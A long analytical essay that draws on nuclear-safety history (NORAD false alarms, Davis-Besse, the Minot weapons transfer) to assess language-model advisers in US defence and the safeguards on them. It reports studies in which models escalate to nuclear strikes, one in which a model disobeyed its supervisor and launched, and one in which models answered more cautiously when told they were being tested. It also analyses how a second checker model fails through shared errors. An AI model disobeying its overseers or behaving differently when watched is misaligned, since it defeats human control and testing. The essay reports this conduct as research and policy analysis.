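INPO also analyses incidents and circulates the lessons. Carroll found that nearly every notice named someone to call, because written reports rarely contain enough detail to apply a lesson at another plant. A typical plant formally identified over 2,000 problems a year, 90 percent of which its staff would have ignored ten years earlier.

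That is roughly a tenfold increase in recording, which was the step NORAD had handled worst before June 1980. The increase does not show that the plants became ten times safer, or how much of any improvement was due to INPO. The chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, credited both her agency and the industry with the progress of the 1990s. She mentioned better maintenance, more attention to risk, and plants' investigations of their own failures.

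The plants were better at recording problems than at explaining and repairing them. Carroll found that investigators wanted to dig for causes, while their managers wanted a list of practical fixes. The two groups negotiated over the final report, which often weakened the recommendations. One chemical company avoided this by having its investigators present only facts and causes. The managers then had to understand the problem well enough to find a solution themselves.

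### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002 the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered a pineapple-sized hole in the steel lid of its reactor. An earlier near miss at the same plant could have warned the operators of Three Mile Island. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) explains that cooling water containing boric acid had leaked from cracked tubes and eaten through six inches of steel, probably over several years. Only a thin lining, which had begun to bulge, was holding the water in.

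NRC inspectors had seen acid deposits on the lid and air monitors clogged with acid, but did not realize how serious these signs were. The NRC also rated the owner, FirstEnergy, as a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions, which made the plant's decline harder to discover.

The NRC could have shut Davis-Besse down. After another plant found cracked tubes, the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect theirs by the end of 2001 or explain why they could safely wait. It drafted a shutdown order for Davis-Besse but let FirstEnergy keep the plant running until mid-February 2002. GAO's consultants found that the NRC had underestimated the risk, and even the NRC's own estimate was above the level it normally accepted.

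The NRC's inspector general concluded that staff had allowed the delay largely because they worried about what a shutdown would cost the owner. The agency's chairman sharply criticized that finding, according to Engineering News-Record's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*, and the NRC (2004) complained to GAO that its draft report lacked balance. Whatever the motive, the agency compromised even though it had the power and a reason to stop the reactor.

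GAO did not examine INPO's role, but if INPO kept to its usual schedule, its inspectors probably visited at least once while the acid was corroding the reactor. INPO's evaluations are private, so outsiders could not check what the inspectors had noticed. A shared record would not have been enough anyway, because the NRC had known for years that such reactors could crack and corrode but had not treated this as urgent.

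### Six missiles from Minot

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles under one wing. The crew thought the missiles were unarmed. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) traces the mistake to a change of plan. Staff at Minot had decided to send a different set of missiles, but the daily work documents still listed the original set, which had its warheads in place.

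Four groups should then have checked the missiles: the crew that opened the storage building, the crew that towed them, the aircraft's crew chief and the flight crew. None did so properly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* reports that the officer who made the last check looked under only one wing, where the missiles were unarmed. The bomber then stood at Barksdale for nine hours before a crew there followed the procedure and discovered the warheads.

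Sagan's review of Schlosser gives this as an example of everyone assuming that somebody else would check. The Defense Science Board's findings suggest that the checks had also weakened over the years. The first check was supposed to take about 45 minutes and finish before any other work began, but towing crews had started hitching up the trailer while it was still going on. Signs and orange cones had once marked unarmed missiles, but by 2007 Minot used a sheet of paper instead. The Air Force had also dropped signed handovers between groups for bomber weapons but kept them for the warheads of its land-based missiles.

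Inspectors had missed all this. The board's task force also found that official reports had warned for at least a decade of declining attention to nuclear weapons, with little lasting effect. After the Air Force abolished SAC in 1992, it divided the nuclear forces among three commands that mainly did other work. By 2007 no headquarters above the bomber wing concentrated on the nuclear mission.

The Air Force responded with many more inspections. In April 2013, a follow-up review described the nuclear force as "professional, disciplined, committed" (Burns, 2014, *Cheating nuclear force described as 'thoroughly professional' in 2013*). The Air Force suspended 19 launch officers at Minot that same month. In August, a missile base in Montana failed an inspection, and at least 90 of its officers later faced discipline over cheating on exams.

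Larry Welch, the retired general who had led the 2008 and 2013 reviews, then led another with John Harvey, a retired admiral. Their report for the Department of Defense (2014) describes how the extra inspections had themselves become a problem. Commanders added procedures after each failure and spent their time preparing for the next visit. Test scores had come to decide careers, which put pressure on officers to cheat. The Pentagon had removed most of the surplus paperwork from a programme that checks whether people are fit for nuclear duty, but Welch and Harvey found no commander who had stopped doing that paperwork. Most commanders admitted that they kept doing it to protect themselves from inspectors.

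Welch and Harvey thought the earlier reforms had brought real improvements but disappointed because of a "lack of clear ownership". The 2008 review had said much the same. This time the secretary of defense changed how inspections worked and put a four-star general in charge of the Air Force's nuclear forces, according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Releases Nuclear Reviews* (2014).

### Five conditions compared

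Five conditions come up repeatedly in these cases:

| Condition | Weapon refits, to 1990 | Nuclear power, to 2002 | Air Force nuclear forces, 2007 to 2014 | Missile warning, 1979 and 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside investigators | Yes, from 1985 | Yes | Yes, under a retired Air Force general | Yes |
| Protection for people who report | Partial | Varied by plant | Weak | No formal scheme known |
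| Shared record of incidents | Gaps in safety data | Yes | Reports existed but had little effect | None for computer errors until June 1980 |
| Authority to stop operations | Used in 1990 | Not used in time | Unclear | Partial |
| One owner for the whole system | No, two departments | Yes, for each plant | No | No |

Outside investigators looked at all four systems, including those that hardly changed. GAO reported faults in NORAD's computers in 1978, but the Air Force accepted the computers anyway. Outsiders had more influence when leaders had to answer to an audience, as Energy Department officials did before the Senate and chief executives did at INPO's meetings. Some reviewers were close to the organizations they reviewed. Welch had commanded SAC and served as the Air Force's chief of staff, which helped him understand the bases he visited but may also have made him too ready to trust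 them.

Protection for people who report is harder to judge. Peurifoy and Spray worked for a laboratory under the Energy Department, so Air Force officers could overrule them but did not control their careers. Airmen had less protection. In September 1980 a repairman dropped a tool into a missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, causing a fuel leak and later an explosion. Sagan writes that the Air Force blamed an airman who had switched on a fan and died, although his surviving partner insisted that the dead man had been following orders. Regulators can have the same trouble. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) points out that the NRC made plant owners restore trust between workers and managers, while many NRC staff distrusted their own managers.

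So far as is known, people working in the missile warning system had no immunity comparable to what NASA offered pilots. NORAD's officers had avoided an awkward subject when they briefed Senator Hart.

Nobody could shut down missile warning for repairs, as operators can shut down a reactor, because the country would have been unable to detect a missile attack in the meantime. NORAD could cut off its outgoing data or move the work to its backup computer, and it did both in June 1980. SAC's duty officer had less freedom until his instructions changed in July.

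Nuclear organizations seem to have learned fastest when one of them could both see a fault and fix it, and slowest when a repair involved several. SAC took the bombs off its airborne alert in a day, and in 1980 it changed its rule for alerting crews within weeks. It could make both changes within its own command. Refitting weapons required two government departments to agree, and replacing NORAD's computers involved several commands and took eighteen years.

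Davis-Besse's owner wanted to keep the reactor running. The Navy avoided this problem by setting up a safety programme called SUBSAFE after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people on board. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill describes SUBSAFE as a division of powers. Managers responsible for cost and schedule can choose only among designs that a separate technical authority has approved, and a third office enforces the rules.

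Before 1963 the Navy lost a submarine outside combat about every three years. From then until the commission reported in 2011, it lost none with SUBSAFE certification. At the old rate, it would have lost about sixteen. Better submarines must account for part of the difference, and the comparison excludes uncertified submarines, but the change is too large to be luck. It also shows that organizations can learn despite secrecy and military hierarchy. However, the Navy was responding to the loss of *Thresher*, a disaster that nobody could describe as the system working properly, and NORAD's false alarms never led to such a disaster.

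### How far the comparison can go

The table has only four cases, and five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, so it cannot show which condition made the difference or whether any of them works without the others. Several entries are also matters of judgement. For example, one could count the Air Force's chief of staff as the owner of missile warning, although he had far too many other duties.

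The cases are also unusual. They are well documented because something went badly wrong or because outsiders admired the result. Organizations that quietly fixed their problems or kept their failures secret would not appear among them.

Some of the evidence for these conditions comes from people who had their own reasons to recommend them. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Minot Investigations* criticized another review of the incident for promoting nuclear weapons instead of concentrating on fixing the problems. Calling for a powerful owner can also help win rank and money for a neglected force. The history of NORAD's computers is better evidence of the need for a powerful owner, because GAO's auditors reached the same conclusion and had no nuclear mission to promote.

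## Language-model advisers in defence and the safeguards placed on them

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website where its staff can use commercial language models. Nine months later more than 1.7 million of its 3 million people had used it, according to the Pentagon. The Air Force once took eighteen years to replace NORAD's computers, though a missile warning system is much harder to buy than a website for office work. Because GenAI.mil was adopted so quickly, Congress and the Pentagon are still writing rules for tools that most of the staff have already used.

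### Who uses language models, and for what

GenAI.mil began with Google's Gemini. At the end of August 2026 the Pentagon added Grok and a military version of ChatGPT. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT* that OpenAI and Grok's maker have contracts worth up to $200 million each, and that Google and Anthropic also won contracts.

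Officials, suppliers and reporters have given different figures for the number of users:

| Date in 2026 | Source | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI | "used by 3 million" |
| June | Hale | 1.5 million users |
| Late June | Department of War | over 1.6 million in six months |
| End of August | Department of War | over 1.7 million in nine months |
| September | Graham | over 2 million in one week |

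The first figure, from OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), is evidently the number of people allowed to use the site. The last figure is a senior official's claim, which Graham reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026). If it is right, either at least 300,000 people joined in the weeks after ChatGPT arrived, or officials had changed how they count users.

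Most of these people probably use the site lightly. The Department of War counted "tens of millions of prompts" in the first six months, an average of roughly one prompt a fortnight to two a week for each of the 1.6 million users. Staff had also set up hundreds of thousands of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, so some use is much heavier than the average.

Officials mostly describe office work. The August release mentions market research for purchasing staff and supply management for logisticians. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes officials using the site to draft reports that Congress had requested. A task force is also helping the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps to streamline their work, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force* (Collins, 2026). The claim that many tasks now take days instead of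 months comes from the department, which runs the programme.

The Department of War has certified the tools on GenAI.mil for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. Missile warning data and war plans are classified, so staff may not put them into the site. Its large number of users is therefore a poor measure of how much people use language models in intelligence work or operational planning.

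Less is public about the use of language models on classified networks. In November 2024 Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced that they would offer the model Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies on systems cleared for secret data. In June 2025 Anthropic released versions of Claude made for national security work and said that agencies were already using them. It listed strategic planning and intelligence analysis among the uses. Anthropic's statement is good evidence that agencies use these models, since a supplier would gain little by inventing customers who could contradict it, but it does not show how widely they use them.

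Evidence from other countries is thinner still. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had used an early version of Meta's Llama model to build a military intelligence tool. Their research paper describing the tool does not show that any unit used it. The Guardian reported in March 2025 that Israel's signals intelligence agency, Unit 8200, had trained a language model on intercepted Palestinian conversations, but that it was unclear whether the agency was using the model.

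### Near nuclear command

No government is known to have put a language model into its missile warning system or its chain of nuclear command. US Strategic Command, which took over SAC's nuclear mission, has shown interest in AI more generally. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, said in October 2024 that AI would improve the command's decision-making but must never make the decisions.

That still allows many kinds of advice. A model could summarize the intelligence on whether an attack is likely, compare reports from several sensors, or draft the options that staff put before a president. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that models may shape the assessments that reach decision-makers even where humans keep the decision. A model could do so without any connection to the nuclear command system. If an analyst uses one to write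 a summary that a nuclear commander reads, the model has contributed to the commander's understanding of the situation, possibly without the commander knowing it.

### What the safeguards require

In this area, "safeguard" can mean a law, a promise, or a feature that a user may ignore.

| Safeguard | What it requires | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use | A human decides whether to use nuclear weapons | Political pledges, and American policy since December 2024 |
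| Human judgement over weapons | Operators can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force | Pentagon directive, which officials can waive |
| Testing | The Pentagon has a framework for assessing AI models | Required by the defence act for fiscal year 2026 |
| Human sign-off on advice | An official makes the final decision | Usual practice; no general law known |
| Second model as checker | Nothing | Optional for users of GenAI.mil |
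| Logging | Systems keep records of users' activity | Required by federal security standards |
| Supplier limits | Whatever the contract says | In dispute since early 2026 |
| Incident reporting | Officials report waivers for weapons; developers report some incidents to states | No general duty known for bad advice |

The best-known pledge came on 16 November 2024 in Lima, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was a political statement, with no way to check whether either side keeps to it. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, as having said something similar.

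A month after the Lima meeting, Congress made a related principle American policy in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025. Under the act, AI should not compromise the safeguards on nuclear weapons, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use them requires positive human action. The act does not lapse when the president who signed it leaves office. But both texts are about making and carrying out the decision, so a president could rely on a language model's bad summary and still comply with them.

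The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, an older statement of American nuclear policy, went further by promising to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as executing it. The Biden administration repeated this promise in its October 2024 framework for AI in national security, which also required agencies to test high-impact systems. President Trump ordered a review of his predecessor's AI policies in January 2025, so neither document reliably shows what agencies must do now. Even the older wording would allow a model to write the summary, as long as a person was involved.

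The main rule for weapons is Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, section 1061 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress whenever it waives the directive, and to give the reason and expected duration. Neither the directive nor the reporting rule applies when an officer asks a model to summarize intelligence, because the officer is not operating a weapon.

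Congress has done more about testing. LawAI, a legal research institute, lists a framework for assessing and overseeing AI models among the important parts of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, along with a steering committee on the future of AI. The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* describes a duty to prepare policy for evaluating and governing advanced systems, including artificial general intelligence, before they arrive. The act, now Public Law 119-60, has a separate subtitle on AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). These provisions order the Pentagon to write policy, so how strict the tests become depends on what it writes.

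Intelligence agencies have a more concrete duty under section 6602 to track how their AI systems perform, according to *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that lobbied on the bill. The agencies have to document each system's capabilities, limits and data sources, and keep testing it. This is the American rule most similar to keeping a record of computer errors, which NORAD did not do before June 1980.

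Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reports that the Pentagon put ChatGPT through months of security testing before adding it to GenAI.mil. Such tests mainly check whether someone could break into a system or steal its data, so a model can pass them and still summarize a report wrongly.

GenAI.mil has features meant to improve its answers. Gemini can retrieve documents and search the web before it replies, which the Department of War says "dramatically reduces" hallucinations (statements that a model has made up). The department also offers free training to all its staff. An Air Force Personnel Center article, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, suggests that people can now get "a first, second and third opinion" from the three models. Users don't have to ask for a second opinion, and how useful one is depends on whether the models make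 the same mistakes.

Federal security standards require government cloud systems to keep audit records, which usually show who used a system and when. These records help in investigating a leak, but they do not show which answers were wrong unless a user notices and reports the error.

Suppliers can also limit what customers do with their models. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, which wanted the right to use it for any lawful purpose, then declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. Neither of Anthropic's limits covers advice to an official who makes the final decision. A supplier's limits also hold only as long as the customer accepts them, because the Pentagon can turn to another company.

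State laws on reporting AI incidents barely cover military use. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. Both laws place the duty on the company that develops the model, not on an agency that uses it, and California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A developer might have to report a dangerous fault found during military use if the military told the company about it. A summary that misled a command post for six minutes and did no harm would almost certainly not be a reportable incident.

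Congress may add to these rules. In June, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced *S. 4656* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill on secure and accountable military AI, which went to the Armed Services Committee. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate panel had approved new provisions by July. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) notes that, as of mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defence act for fiscal year 2027, while the Senate's version had only passed committee. Advocates were still pressing for stronger rules in the act, including the Center for American Progress in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

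### What simulated crises show

Outsiders cannot see the advice that models give on classified networks, so researchers have tested models in invented crises. In an early and much-cited study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make decisions for invented nations in scenarios that included a cyberattack and an invasion. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts that all five escalated significantly at the start, but peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and violent or nuclear actions were rare outliers. Xu and colleagues (2025) tested twelve newer models and found cases in which a model disobeyed its supervisor's orders and launched a nuclear strike.

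The models of 2024 are long out of date. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action. Both sides moved at the same time, with about thirty options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

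Counting both sides of the game against its copy, each model appeared 14 times. Payne's percentages correspond to these numbers of appearances:

| Model | Nuclear alerts or threats | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up about 7 percent of choices. Opponents backed down only a quarter of the time after a nuclear threat or strike.

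Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour the most. It used nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and lost to both rivals, but it used them in every game with a deadline and won three-quarters of those games. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the change. The result still matters for missile warning, where decisions always have a deadline.

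Payne also built accidents into the game. With a small probability, the program replaced a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was a mistake. At least one accident happened in 86 percent of the games. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars began this way. The model had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and a wider nuclear campaign in the other, and the program replaced each with all-out war. The same kind of accident would have been harmless lower on the scale, but the model had already escalated close to the top.

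Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, asked shorter questions and many more of them. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation, and varied the country and the wording. Eight models answered every version five times, giving 380,560 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of responses, but threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model.

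The same model often gave different advice when asked again. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and on 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not see this variation. Greater consistency did not always mean more restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

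The models' choices also varied with the country they advised. They chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of responses when they advised North Korea and in 10 percent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and some of the variation may be sensible.

The two studies suggest that a model's choices depend heavily on the set-up. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 12 of its 14 appearances in Payne's games, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark. The newer model may be more cautious, but the tasks also differed. Payne's models played long contests that one side had to win, whereas each benchmark scenario ended after the model picked one of five options.

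Small changes in wording can have large effects on a model's decisions. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models decide whether to launch a nuclear strike that guaranteed victory over an opponent who could not retaliate. When its side was winning anyway, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Adding an instruction to the English prompt to write out all its analysis in English raised the rate to 93 percent, while an instruction to reason in Japanese gave a rate of 37 percent. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language. Each figure rests on only 30 runs, and the game rewarded launching by design, so the differences are more informative than the rates.

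Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. He varied the chance of success, public support, casualties and cost, and collected 12,800 answers. In half the cases he added a sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. This lowered the average score from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the models without the added sentence, while civilian casualties had the largest influence on 12 with it. Chupilkin does not conclude that the models were deceiving anyone, and his cue was much blunter than a real test would be. But a Pentagon test before deployment could easily make a model look more cautious than it is in use if the model recognizes that it is being tested.

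### From a game to a command post

In most of these studies the models played a leader, whereas real advisers give their work to someone who can reject it. A bad recommendation does harm only if an official follows it or if it changes what the official believes about the situation, and researchers can't determine either from a model's answers alone. An experienced officer might reject a proposal to threaten a nuclear strike but still accept the summary of events that came with it.

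It is also hard to say how people would have done. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with their models' answers. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive. But that comparison used older models, and the experts, like the models, had nothing at stake in the game.

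The systems in military use differ from those in the studies. ChatGPT on GenAI.mil is a version adapted for the military, and agencies can add their own instructions, documents and tools. Touchent's result suggests that a single added instruction can more than double how often a model makes an extreme recommendation. The models also change quickly. By December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released newer models than the ones Jensen and colleagues tested in their study published that August.

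A study of a real war comes closer to an adviser's work. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) gave models only the information available at successive moments early in the 2026 Middle East conflict and asked them to predict what would happen next. The models reasoned well about military posture and material limits, and were generally more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on the politics of a conflict with many parties. They first predicted quick containment and only later described a wider escalation. The conflict had not ended when the researchers finished, so they could not give the models a final score.

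All these studies mainly test what a model would do or predict when given a description of a situation. The officers of 1979 and 1980 had to decide whether the description was true. To learn how a language model would affect that judgement, researchers could give officers a mixture of real and false warnings, some with a model's summary and some without, and measure how often and how quickly the officers tell real from false. Jensen and colleagues likewise recommend studying people and models together, and testing each system as an agency has configured it.

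## What the warning record predicts for these safeguards

Researchers began applying accident theories to AI several years before soldiers were using language models. Their work helps show which parts of the missile warning record should apply to language-model advisers. Those parts support five pessimistic predictions about how organizations will handle an adviser's mistakes, but there are also good reasons for one hopeful prediction.

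### Accident theory applied to AI

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, examined how weapons that choose their own targets could cause catastrophic accidents. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, extended the argument to AI in general. He thought many AI systems had both of Perrow's properties: they are complex, because nobody can fully trace how a trained network reaches its output, and tightly coupled, because they act fast and often inside larger networks. He also repeated Perrow's warning that a safeguard such as a monitor or an automatic shut-off is one more part that can fail without anyone noticing, and that it may encourage users to take more risks.

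Maas made an exception for systems whose output passes through slow human organizations. If a decision is not urgent, people have time to notice an error, and a human reviewer can be an effective safeguard. Most advisers fit this exception. A model that summarizes intelligence for a weekly meeting is opaque but loosely coupled, while the same model is much more tightly coupled if an officer has four minutes to act on its summary. Perrow's theory therefore predicts little about advisers in general, and more about those used under a deadline.

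Dietterich (2018) used high-reliability theory in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* to argue that people and AI systems doing risky work must together function as a high-reliability organization, and that nobody should deploy AI where this is impossible. His example was face recognition, which police used at 15 public events in South Wales to find 234 wanted people, with 2,451 false alarms. Officers at an event can check each alarm carefully, but an officer whose body camera flags a possibly armed person in front of him cannot. Dietterich also wanted AI systems to watch their human colleagues for complacency and halt operations if they detected it, though Perrow would have counted this monitoring as another part that can fail.

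Two papers from 2026 focus on organizations. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) take their title from Diane Vaughan's account of how NASA came to accept risky operations as normal. They find four causes in the *Challenger* explosion, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes: pressure to produce, confidence based on earlier successes, a division of labour that keeps bad news from decision-makers, and regulators who lose their independence. They see all four in the companies that build AI, and warn that a company can complete every safety process and still drift into disaster. They acknowledge that, because they chose cases that ended badly, the cases show how drift happens, but not how often it leads to failure.

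Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, draw similar lessons from Chernobyl, the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank and other failures. They reject the idea that AI is too new for existing safety knowledge to apply.

Both papers are closer to Sagan's view than to Perrow's. Most of the predictions below are based on Sagan's obstacles to learning, which do not depend on tight coupling.

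### Errors that people catch will go unrecorded

Before June 1980, an officer at NORAD could recognize a computer error and dismiss it without leaving a record. An officer who finds a mistake in a model's summary can likewise correct the sentence and send the summary on. The system has probably stored the original answer, but nobody has marked it as wrong.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six filters between an AI failure and a public database. Someone has to detect harm, recognize that AI caused it, make a record that survives, and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit its definitions. If each filter passed half of the failures that reached it, 1 in 64 would reach the database. A mistake that someone corrects in time usually fails the first filter, because it did no harm. Maas adds that people may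 not know what a near miss with an AI system looks like.

Some early evidence comes from hospitals. FedScoop reports that the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs found that the department's health service had given clinical staff AI chat tools but had limited ability to monitor errors. An earlier memo, described in FedAgent's *VA Watchdog Flags Patient Safety Risks from AI Use*, found no formal mechanism to "identify, track, or resolve" the risks of generative AI. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) examined 36 AI incidents with public sources. In 19 of them, no monitoring alert fired, and people discovered the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. Those incidents were serious enough to become public, so near misses presumably leave even less of a record.

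Congress may change this for the Pentagon. According to the House Armed Services Committee, Section 1501 of the draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would set up a programme to report, track, analyse and remedy AI incidents. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, describes the programme as the first of its kind. It says the programme would include protected disclosures, but that other details remain vague. How much the programme would change depends largely on whether "incident" covers bad advice that an officer caught.

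An agency could test this prediction at little expense. Specialists would grade a random sample of the adviser's answers, then check how many of the serious errors they found staff had already reported. If staff had reported more than half, the prediction would be wrong. Staff might report that many, since NASA's confidential scheme persuaded pilots to report their own mistakes. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends a similar approach for AI, with reporting channels that take little effort and protection for people who use them.

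### Investigators will blame a user, a prompt or a model version

The military's best-known explanations for its false alarms were a wrong tape and a 46-cent chip. In both cases, it could easily replace or forbid the thing it blamed. An organization whose language model gives bad advice has at least three similar explanations available: the user should have checked the answer, someone worded the prompt badly, or the fault was in a model version that the supplier has since withdrawn. Any of these may be true. The last is especially convenient because the suspect version may be gone before anyone investigates.

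Recent accidents with other automated systems fit the pattern. In August 2017 the destroyer USS *John McCain* collided with an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca, and ten sailors died. According to *Machine Failing*, the Navy initially blamed the crew, but investigators later pointed to the ship's navigation software. In its own review, the Navy criticized designers for adding automation without considering its effect on operators trained on older equipment.

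In 2018, an Uber test car killed a cyclist. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, although the automated system had also failed to recognize the victim. Kroll and colleagues discuss this case and borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system over which they had little control. They expect the same to happen to a nurse who overlooks a chatbot's dangerous drug recommendation. A side effect of requiring a human to approve every answer is that this person can be blamed for the system's errors.

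The *McCain* case also shows that later investigators can identify design faults. Officials can too, as Brown did in August 1980 when he told Carter about the missing monitor and the weak error checks. The prediction is therefore only that the first official explanation of a serious failure will name one person, prompt or version, and that the first repair will change nothing else.

This prediction would fail if investigators regularly asked why the organization had given the adviser that task, and if their repairs prevented whole classes of error. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, recommend examining the properties of the whole system near an accident instead of looking for a root cause. Barkett and colleagues propose independent investigators like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which publishes its findings in full. But *Open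 Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that collecting information about incidents does not by itself produce learning, and calls the analysis of AI incidents "nascent".

### Added checkers will share the adviser's errors

A second model is an attractive safeguard because it is cheap and can read every answer. How much it helps depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes. If each model fails at a rate p, and a share β of those failures has a common cause, they fail together at a rate of about βp + ((1 − β)p)².

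Studies of language models usually report a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if two models' errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how it determines joint errors. When two models each accept false claims at a rate p, the chance that both accept the same false claim is:

p² + ρp(1 − p)

When errors are rare, this is approximately ρp and the common-cause formula is approximately βp, so we can use the measured correlation in place of β.

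Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge whether claims were true. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models whether one sentence follows from another. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on benchmark questions. The table shows the results of the common-cause formula using the correlations from these three studies, assuming an adviser and a checker that are each wrong 1 time in 20.

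| Source of the correlation | Value used for β | Both wrong | Adviser's errors that the checker catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, for comparison | 0 | 1 in 400 | 95 percent |
| Gorbett and colleagues, written answers | 0.25 | 1 in 72 | 72 percent |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.38 | 1 in 50 | 60 percent |
| Kohli | 0.39 | 1 in 49 | 59 percent |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.46 | 1 in 42 | 53 percent |

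The checker is still worth having, since it catches more than half of the errors. But an agency that assumed the two models' errors were independent would expect about one undetected error in 400 answers and get five to ten times as many. The real figure could be even higher, because these models judged the same material separately, and Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors correlate more when one model judges another's writing.

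Buying the checker from a different company helps less than one would hope. One of Gorbett and colleagues' tests read the models' internal activity instead of their answers. In that test, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another way of reading the activity, that share did not fall at all. Better models may not help either, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that more accurate models have more errors in common. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance.

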